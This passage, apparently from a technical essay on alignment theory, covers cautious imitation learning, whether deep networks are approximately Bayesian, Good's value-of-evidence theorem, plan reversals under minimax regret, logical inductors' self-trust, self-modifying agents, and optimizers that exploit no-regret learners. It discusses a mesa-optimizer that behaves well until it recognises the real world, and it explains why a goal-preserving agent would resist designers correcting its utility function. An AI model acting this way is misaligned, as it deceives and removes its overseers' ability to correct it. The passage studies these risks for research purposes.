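Cohen presented the algorithm as protection against a worse kind of proxy. A learned hypothesis might itself be a capable agent with its own goal, called a mesa-optimizer, that predicts correctly until an error would serve that goal. Christiano replied with a hard case. Suppose there are $N$ equally probable hypotheses, of which one is true, and $N$ risky decisions. On one unknown decision, all the false hypotheses agree on a catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single false hypothesis disagrees with the rest. The learner always sees one hypothesis disagree with all the others and can't tell whether that one is true, so it has to ask every time. The number of questions therefore grows as $1/w$, where $w$ is the prior weight of the true hypothesis, and a correct model of a human may have an extremely small prior weight.

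Kosoy responded with a sketch for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose the harmful hypotheses have a total prior weight of at most $m$. The learner acts only if the hypotheses on one side outweigh those on the other by more than $m$, or if nobody is left on the other side. Otherwise it asks. At first, each answer eliminates roughly half of the remaining weight. When the remaining weight is down to about $m$, each answer eliminates at least one hypothesis, and the learner has already discarded all hypotheses with a weight below $w$. The number of questions is therefore of order

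$$\log\frac1m + \frac{m}{w}.$$

With $m = 0.001$ and $w = 0.00001$, this is about 110, whereas $1/w$ is 100,000. The important quantity is $m/w$, which is 4 for the mouse. Christiano accepted the argument but thought the ratio might well be $2^{100}$ or more in realistic cases. Kosoy was more optimistic that a suitable prior would keep it small. The dispute is unresolved because nobody has measured this ratio for a realistic prior.

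### Does the guarantee carry over to deep learning?

In the same discussion, the AI researcher Evan Hubinger argued that the Bayesian guarantee may not apply to neural networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to a network's parameters to reduce its errors. Exact Bayesian inference takes so much computation that developers with any realistic amount of computing power will prefer gradient descent. Hubinger agreed that gradient descent must be doing something approximately Bayesian, but compared it to finding only the most probable hypothesis. The imitator is safe because it keeps several hypotheses and acts only when they agree, whereas a network that has settled on the corner goal has no other hypothesis to compare it with.

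Kosoy rejected a sharp division between the two. She expects any effective learning algorithm to approximate Bayesian inference, in the sense that it needs little data relative to some rich prior. Developers could also get several hypotheses by training several networks from different random starting points. If ten networks each learned the corner goal independently with probability 0.8, all ten would learn it only about 11% of the time. Hubinger answered that networks from the same training process tend to behave alike. If their errors are strongly correlated, the chance that all ten learn it could be close to 80%.

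Kosoy then proposed training a network on artificial worlds drawn from a simplicity prior. The network would receive a small reward for accurate predictions, a penalty for giving any outcome far too much probability, and neither for asking. Mistakes in these worlds would be harmless and would show whether the network had learned when to ask. Hubinger objected that a capable network with its own goal could behave well until it recognized the real world, for example by reading on the internet that someone had factored a famous large number. Kosoy replied that this would be impossible if the real world were another draw from the prior used in training.

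That is a stronger form of realizability than Hubinger had in mind. He took the word to mean only that the truth has positive prior probability, which does not help a learner that keeps only a more probable rival hypothesis. Once Kosoy explained her meaning, he agreed that realizability was the difficulty but seriously doubted that the assumption would hold in practice. Kosoy considers realizability the main weakness of Cohen and colleagues' result, rather than the difference between deep learning and Bayesian inference. The mouse example shows that this difference still matters, because the mouse's prior gives the true hypothesis a probability of 0.2, and the mouse goes wrong only if it forgets that hypothesis.

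### Are trained networks approximately Bayesian?

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) concludes that training probably does not draw real networks at random from the Bayesian posterior. A noisy version of gradient descent would sample from the posterior in principle, but only after an unrealistically long time. Ordinary gradient descent also departs from the posterior on small scales. However, the paper argues that a network's architecture acts like a sophisticated prior, because simple functions that generalize well take up a disproportionate share of the possible parameter settings.

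Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, compare training with an idealized learner that combines Bayesian updating with regret. After $n$ episodes, it gives a policy with parameters $v$ a weight proportional to $\phi(v)\,e^{-nG_n(v)}$, where $\phi$ is the prior and $G_n$ is the estimated average regret. This is the formula for Hedge, applied to whole policies. Each kind of policy corresponds to a region of parameter space. Its complexity $\lambda$, called the local learning coefficient, measures how quickly the region shrinks as one demands a closer match to the policy's regret. If a simple policy has a regret that is higher by $\Delta G$ and a complexity that is lower by $\Delta\lambda$, the odds in its favour are roughly

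$$n^{\Delta\lambda}\, e^{-n\,\Delta G}.$$

For small $n$, the simpler policy can have more posterior weight despite its higher regret. With $\Delta\lambda = 200$ and $\Delta G = 0.01$, it has more weight for about 250,000 episodes. If revealing mazes are ten times rarer, so that $\Delta G$ is 0.001, this lasts for about 3 million episodes.

If training contains no revealing mazes, $\Delta G$ is zero and the odds become $n^{\Delta\lambda}$, which grows without limit as $n$ increases. This is worse than the fixed 4:1 odds for two single hypotheses. Each goal now corresponds to many parameter settings, and further data rule out those that only nearly fit. The more complex goal loses settings faster, so additional ambiguous data make the simpler proxy more probable.

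Elliott and colleagues tested the theory in a simplified Cheese in the Corner without internal walls. When the cheese was at a random location in 60% of episodes, the mouse typically learned in three stages. It first moved up or left at random, then headed for the corner and took the cheese only if it was on the way, and finally went straight to the cheese. Across 25 networks, the average estimated complexity rose from 28 in the first stage to 126 in the second and 329 in the third. Stopping training in the second stage would leave a mouse that misgeneralizes. These results agree with the theory, but the environment was tiny, and nobody has proved how closely gradient descent follows the idealized posterior.

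Evidence that networks favour simplicity is stronger than evidence that they follow Bayes's rule. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that good generalization requires a bias close to Solomonoff's, and not only the ability to approximate any function, which even a histogram has. It cites a proof that in wide networks, functions that much narrower networks can also compute take up disproportionately large regions of parameter space. Narrow networks are related to short programs but are not the same thing. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) finds that the usual explanations all appeal to a preference for simple models among those that fit the data perfectly. Classical theory proves a link between generalization and the simplicity of a whole class of models, but there is no such proof for the simplicity of an individual model.

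Even if a network strongly prefers simplicity, its bias might not match Solomonoff's prior. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) discusses work by Mingard and colleagues, who see a qualitative similarity between the two, but doubts that treating a network's bias as a stand-in for a universal prior is useful or even meaningful. It recommends studying the particular assumptions built into networks instead. This is good advice for predicting misgeneralization, because with Solomonoff's weights a difference of two bits in either direction decides which goal the mouse favours, and a vague resemblance to his prior is not enough to predict such a small difference. *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (2025) adds that ordinary networks have no easily interpreted prior and need massive amounts of data.

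Researchers can instead predict an agent's behavior directly from how it was trained. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each in over 250 unfamiliar environments. Many of these agents are trained in several stages with different goals. The order of the stages would not affect the final posterior of a Bayesian that treats its examples as independent, but researchers still know comparatively little about how it affects a trained network's behavior in new situations.

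## Whether an agent keeps its goals

Training influences which goal an agent starts with, but the agent may still behave differently later. It may abandon its plans or lose trust in its own future judgement, or other agents may steer it. Each of these can happen even if the agent's goal stays the same, so each needs to be addressed separately.

### Plans and free evidence

A Bayesian agent that maximizes expected utility is dynamically consistent, meaning it has no reason to abandon its plan. If it conditions on each observation and then picks the best action, it will carry out the plan it judged best in advance, as explained in the case for conditioning. But it will do so even if a misspecified prior led it to choose a bad plan.

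Such an agent also never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before it acts. The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof in 1967, in reply to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why we should prefer probabilities based on more evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds the same idea in an unpublished note by Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and Savage's 1954 book. Suppose an agent can choose an act $A_j$ now or first observe a result $E_k$. Let $f(j,k)=\sum_i P(H_i)P(E_k\mid H_i)u_{ij}$ be what act $A_j$ contributes to expected utility through the cases where the result is $E_k$, with $u_{ij}$ for the utility of $A_j$ under hypothesis $H_i$. Then

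$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k)\;\ge\;\max_j\sum_k f(j,k).$$

The left side is the value of looking first and the right side is the value of choosing now. An agent that looks can pick a different act for each result, or the same act for all of them, so looking can't lower its expected utility. The two sides are equal only if one act is best for every result.

The village fair's payoff was 10 outdoors in dry weather and 2 outdoors in rain, compared with 5 and 4 indoors. Suppose the chance of rain is 50%, but will be 90% if the barometer falls and 10% if it stays steady, and that both readings are equally likely. Without checking the barometer, the village holds the fair outdoors and expects a payoff of 6. If it checks, it moves the fair indoors after a fall and expects 4.1, or keeps it outdoors after a steady reading and expects 9.2. The average is 6.65, so the reading is worth 0.65.

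In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms points out several hidden assumptions in the proof of Good's theorem. One is that looking must not change the thing observed. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, which uses it up. The agent must also be certain that it will condition correctly and then choose the best act. A prisoner who expects a "mindworm" to make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes has good reason not to look. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" without such conditions.

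The theorem also fails for evidential decision theory, which BRIAs generally follow. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem offers a look inside the closed box, and predicts just as accurately for people who accept. Someone who has seen the contents will take both boxes whatever they are, so accepting the offer is a sign that the closed box is empty. Skyrms concludes that an evidential decision theorist would presumably refuse a free look. Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that looking first is rational only as a way to make one's act depend on the answer to a question.

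### A plan that reverses overnight

Minimax regret is not dynamically consistent, even when the agent learns nothing between choices. Suppose an agent can take option C today, or wait until tomorrow and then take A or B. The payoffs depend on which of two states is real, and the agent finds out which only after making its final choice.

| Option | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 | Largest regret with A, B and C available | Largest regret with only A and B |
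|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 12 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 12 | 8 | – |

On the first day the rule selects B, so the agent passes up C and waits. By the next day C is no longer available, and the rule selects A. The agent has learned nothing new about the states, and the payoffs of A and B have not changed. But A is the worst of the three options by the standard the agent used on the first day.

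In Halpern and Leung's explanation of procrastination, a student plans to play today and study tomorrow, as a compromise between studying on both days and never studying. By tomorrow, she can no longer get the excellent mark that two days of study might have earned. If she stops comparing her options with that mark, playing again has lower regret than studying.

One reply is to make the agent foresee its own reversals. An earlier paper by Halpern and Leung, *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013), describes "sophisticated" agents that work backward from the last choice to find which plans they will carry out. In the example, such an agent knows it will choose A if it waits, so it takes C today. It keeps to its plan, but its largest regret is 8, whereas it would be 7 if the agent could rely on itself to choose B. The economist Takashi Hayashi, who studied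 sophisticated agents, calculates regret using only the plans they will carry out, but Halpern and Leung think other menus of plans are also defensible.

Halpern and Leung propose keeping forgone opportunities on the menu. If the agent still compares A and B with C tomorrow, the largest regrets remain 12 for A and 7 for B, so it takes B as planned. They prove that this always prevents reversals if the agent receives no new information. But two agents with identical options and beliefs may then choose differently because of opportunities they once had. Many decision theorists consider this irrational, though it is less strange when the agent already judges every act by what it could have had instead.

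### Credal sets and new information

An agent that keeps forgone opportunities in its menu may still change its plan when it learns something. Halpern and Leung describe a student who plans to play and then study. Tomorrow she will find out whether the exam is hard or easy, and either way she will then prefer to play again. Her menu hasn't changed, so the reversal comes from how she updates a set of probability distributions.

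Agents that maximize their worst-case expected payoff have the same problem. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and a second coin whose chance of heads, $q$, could be anything from 0 to 1. An agent can bet that the fair coin landed heads, winning $1.10 if it did and losing $1 if it didn't. Before deciding, it will hear whether the two coins match. In advance, the plan to bet whatever it hears has an expected payoff of 5 cents under every distribution in its credal set.

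If the agent hears that the coins match and conditions each distribution separately, the chance that the fair coin landed heads becomes $q$. Since $q$ could be zero, the bet's worst-case value is a loss of $1, so the agent declines it. If the agent hears that the coins differ, the chance becomes $1-q$, and it declines again. It would therefore pay up to 5 cents not to hear whether the coins match. Bradley and Steele's *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not extend to imprecise beliefs under plausible existing decision rules.

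One remedy is to restrict the sets. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proved that worst-case planners never reverse their plans if their sets are "rectangular", and Hayashi proved a similar result for minimax expected regret. Roughly, a set is rectangular if you can take one member's probabilities for what the agent will hear, combine them with other members' conditional probabilities after each thing it might hear, and always get a distribution in the set. For the two coins, the set must include a distribution in which the fair coin is certain to land tails, whether or not the coins match, so the agent would have to give up its knowledge that the coin is fair. Halpern and Leung acknowledge that real problems often violate rectangularity.

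Infra-Bayesianism changes the update instead. For each distribution in the set, Kosoy and Appel's rule keeps the original probabilities $m(s)$ of the states that remain possible, without scaling them up to one. It also keeps a number $b$, which is the expected payoff from the cases that the observation has ruled out, given what the agent would have done in them. The agent then chooses the action $a$ with the highest value of

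$$\min_{(m,b)}\Big[\sum_s m(s)\,u(a,s)+b\Big].$$

(The full rule also rescales the result, which doesn't affect the choice.) Suppose the agent would have bet if the coins had differed. If they match, betting has the value

$$\Big[1.10\,\tfrac q2-\tfrac{1-q}2\Big]+\Big[1.10\,\tfrac{1-q}2-\tfrac q2\Big]=0.05$$

for every $q$. Declining leaves only the second bracket, which can be as low as −0.50. The agent therefore bets, as it planned.

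The rule works because the updated value of an action is the original value of the whole plan that contains it. As with forgone opportunities, the agent's choice depends on things that did not happen. This makes extra work for a bounded agent, because it must keep track of payoffs in situations it knows it is not in, whereas a Bayesian can forget those payoffs.

### Trusting later beliefs

Agents do not always know how they will revise their beliefs. Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle tells an agent how to treat a probability it may have later, whatever leads to it:

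$$P_{\text{now}}\big(A \mid P_{\text{later}}(A)=p\big)=p.$$

Skyrms uses a condition of this kind to extend Good's theorem to learning without conditioning, including learning by thought alone. The expected utility of the best available act is a convex function of the agent's probabilities, and reflection makes the average of the agent's possible future probabilities equal to its present ones. The agent therefore expects to do at least as well by choosing after its beliefs change as by choosing now. If an hour of thought will move the village's forecast of rain from 50% to either 90% or 10%, that hour is worth 0.65, the same as the barometer reading.

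This assumes that the village can trust the result. Suppose the forecaster is coming down with a fever that will push the forecast to 90% or 10% at random, whatever the weather. The expected change is still zero, but acting on the new forecast would send the fair indoors half the time for no reason, and the village would expect 5.25 instead of 6. The principle of no expected change therefore can't distinguish learning from distortion. Reflection can, because it fails for the fever, just as it fails for someone who expects to feel sure of driving safely after several drinks. The forecaster and the drinker should both let someone else decide. Skyrms treats reflection as a sign that the agent regards a coming change as learning, so an agent need not satisfy it for every change it foresees.

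A bounded agent can't assume reflection even for its own healthy reasoning, because it doesn't yet know how reliable that reasoning will be. The principle is also false for some sentences. Let $\phi$ be the sentence "tomorrow my probability for this sentence will be below 0.5". If tomorrow's probability is exactly 0.5, $\phi$ is false, so the agent's probability for $\phi$ conditional on that should be 0, but under reflection it would be 0.5.

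Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor learns to trust its later prices while allowing for such sentences. Let $\phi_n$ be a sequence of sentences that an efficient program can list, $f(n)$ a day later than $n$, and $p_n$ a threshold. Let $I_n$ be 0 if the price of $\phi_n$ on day $f(n)$ is at or below $p_n$, and let it rise continuously to 1 as that price climbs a small margin above $p_n$. The self-trust theorem states that

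$$\mathbb{E}_n\big[\mathbf 1(\phi_n)\,I_n\big]\;\gtrsim\;p_n\,\mathbb{E}_n\big[I_n\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_n$ is the inductor's expectation on day $n$, $\mathbf 1(\phi_n)$ is 1 if $\phi_n$ is true and 0 otherwise, and $\gtrsim$ means that any shortfall tends to zero as $n$ grows. Suppose an inductor currently considers a sentence unlikely. If we ask how probable the sentence is, given that its price will later be above 95 cents, the inductor will still answer at least about 95%.

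We can see why by treating both sides as prices. One ticket pays $1 if $\phi_n$ is true and its later price is above 95 cents. Another pays $1 if the later price is above 95 cents, whether or not $\phi_n$ is true. If the second ticket costs 40 cents, the first should cost at least 38. Suppose the market offers it for 30. A trader can buy it and sell 0.95 of the second ticket for 38 cents, which leaves 8 cents. If the later price is 95 cents or less, both tickets are worthless. If it is higher, the trader owes 95 cents but can sell a share in $\phi_n$ for more than that. The trader would exploit the market by repeating this trade.

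The continuous margin makes the theorem compatible with the paradoxical sentence $\phi$. The inductor assigns $\phi$ a very low probability conditional on its later price being exactly 50 cents, but roughly 50% conditional on the price being extremely close to 50 cents. The theorem does not limit how long this trust takes to develop. It also concerns the prices that the algorithm would compute, so it does not guarantee that the computer running the algorithm will stay free of faults.

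An agent can trust its later beliefs without keeping its goals. If the village expects to be 95% sure tomorrow that it will rain, it has a reason to expect rain today, but expecting to *want* rain tomorrow gives it no reason to want rain today. The self-trust theorem does not involve a utility function, so an agent could satisfy it perfectly and still replace its goals every day.

### Agents that can rewrite their goals

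In 2008, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system would protect its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions share it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues tested this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), using a model where each action can also set the agent's next policy or utility function. They found that whether the agent protects its goals depends on how it evaluates its future.

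| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Current or modified | Adopts a goal that is always satisfied |
| Ignorant | Its current one | Current | Is indifferent, and may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its current one | Modified | Makes only harmless changes |

Everitt and colleagues describe a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. It can type a command that changes its utility function to one that always equals 1. Suppose the program normally wins 60% of its games, gets a utility of 1 for each win, and discounts each later game by a factor of 0.9. To a hedonistic agent, continuing to play is worth $0.6/(1-0.9)=6$, while typing the command is worth 10. A realistic agent judges future games by its present utility function, which counts wins. Its future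 self would have no reason to try to win, so typing the command is worth close to nothing. An ignorant agent assumes that it will keep playing well whatever it does to itself, so it values typing the command and continuing to play equally.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function in every situation the agent actually reaches. The agent can still modify itself in other ways, such as rewriting its code to run faster. Bill Hibbard had proved earlier that some optimal policy never modifies itself, but his result allows for other optimal policies that do. The new theorem covers all optimal policies. However, it assumes that the agent already knows what each modification would do. It also doesn't rule out tampering with the agent's inputs, so a chess-playing agent could still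 alter the program that reports its wins.

Goal preservation can be harmful. A realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct its utility function, even if it learned the wrong goal in training. If it learns what people value by changing its utility function over time, it will want to stop learning. It may also switch off its own exploration, because exploring usually lowers expected utility under its current beliefs. Thompson sampling, the remedy for AIXI's dogmatic prior, can therefore help such an agent only if the agent cannot remove it.

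By the same reasoning, an agent that follows minimax regret has a motive to modify its policy. In the example with three options, the agent today prefers to take B tomorrow, but it can foresee that it won't. If it could rewrite its policy before giving up C, it would bind itself to B.

### Partners who exploit a learner

Another agent can also steer a learner whose goals never change. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) study a repeated game between a learner whose regret per round tends to zero and an "optimizer" that knows how it learns. Under mild assumptions, the optimizer can get arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value against any such learner, and in some games it can get much more. The Stackelberg value is the most the optimizer could earn per round by publicly committing to a strategy, possibly a random one, and letting the learner choose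 its best reply.

In the game below, based on theirs, the optimizer chooses the row and the learner chooses the column. The optimizer's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. The optimizer earns 2 only when it plays Down and the learner plays Right. But if the optimizer commits to Down more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle. If it commits to Down half the time or less, Right gives the optimizer an average of at most 0.

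Suppose the optimizer plays Up for 500 rounds and then Down for 500, while the learner always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far, which is nearly what Hedge does in a long game. During the first half, the learner settles on Left, whose total reaches 50, while Right stays at 0 and Middle falls to −500. After 50 rounds of Down, Left has lost its lead and the learner switches to Right. Middle is now the best reply, but its total is −450 and takes the remaining 450 rounds to catch up. The learner keeps playing Right during those rounds, and the optimizer earns 2 in each, for a total of 900.

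The learner has no regret at all. It earned a total of zero, and no single action would have earned more over the whole game. But if it had played Middle every time it played Right, it would have gained 450. Swap regret counts such missed gains. If $i_t$ is the learner's action in round $t$ and $r_{i,t}$ is the reward for action $i$, swap regret is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(r_{\pi(i_t),t}-r_{i_t,t}\big),$$

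where $\pi$ is any rule that replaces each action with an action, possibly the same one. Internal regret, which the calibrated forecaster minimizes, considers only one replacement at a time.

Deng and colleagues prove that if a learner's swap regret per round tends to zero, the optimizer can't earn more than the Stackelberg value per round in the long run. If we group the rounds by the learner's action, the action in each group must be close to the best reply to the optimizer's average play there, or the learner would have gained by replacing it. The optimizer therefore earns little more in each group than it would have by publicly committing to that average. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains that in a game like this one, a learner with low swap regret begins collecting fresh evidence when it switches to Right, so Middle soon looks attractive. A known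 method converts any ordinary no-regret algorithm into one with low swap regret.

Low ordinary regret is enough to keep an optimizer from gaining far more than the Stackelberg value if the learner has only two actions, or if the two players' payoffs always add up to the same amount. In general, the learner needs low swap regret. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that for any learner without it, there is a game in which an optimizer can gain far more than the Stackelberg value.

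The protection can be slow to take effect. Lin and Chen (2025), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, show that the optimizer's extra gain per round is at most a constant times the learner's swap regret per round, but the constant depends on the game. In a game described by Hartline it can be arbitrarily large, so a swap regret of 0.005 per round might let the optimizer gain 0.5. Lin and Chen also note that the protection can fail when the learner has private information, such as a bidder's knowledge of what an item is worth to them. The learner then needs a stronger guarantee than low swap regret.

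A Bayesian can fall for the same trick. If it assumes that the optimizer plays Up with some unknown but constant probability, its forecasts follow the overall frequency of Up, and it switches from Left to Right at almost the same time as the learner above. A Bayesian that gave reasonable prior weight to a sudden change of strategy would notice the change within a few rounds and play Middle. A good prior can therefore work much faster than low swap regret, but only if the designer anticipates the trick.

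### If the traders had goals

The traders in a logical inductor have betting strategies but no goals, and a BRIA's hypotheses all compete for the same reward. When wealth moves between traders or hypotheses, the agent's beliefs or choices change, but its goal does not. We can only conjecture what would happen if each trader also had a goal and the agent pursued an average of these goals, weighted by the traders' wealth.

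In the example of the two Kelly bettors who started with $75 and $25, a wet day raises the first bettor's share of the money from 75% to 84%. The influence of that bettor's goal would rise with it. Neither bettor wants anything different, and forecasting rain well is no evidence that one goal is better than the other. Measured by the original weights, the agent's goals have changed. A realistic agent, in Everitt and colleagues' sense, would try to keep the weights at 75% and 25%.

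The traders might not see a shift in their weights as a change in the agent's goals. Each expected to gain from the bet by their own beliefs, so both could have agreed in advance that the winner should gain influence. The agent would then be following its original plan when the weights shifted. Whether its goals have changed seems to depend on whether we identify them with the weights or with the rule for changing the weights. Either way, an outsider who could choose what the traders bet on might enrich those whose goals suited the outsider, without ever giving the agent a false belief.
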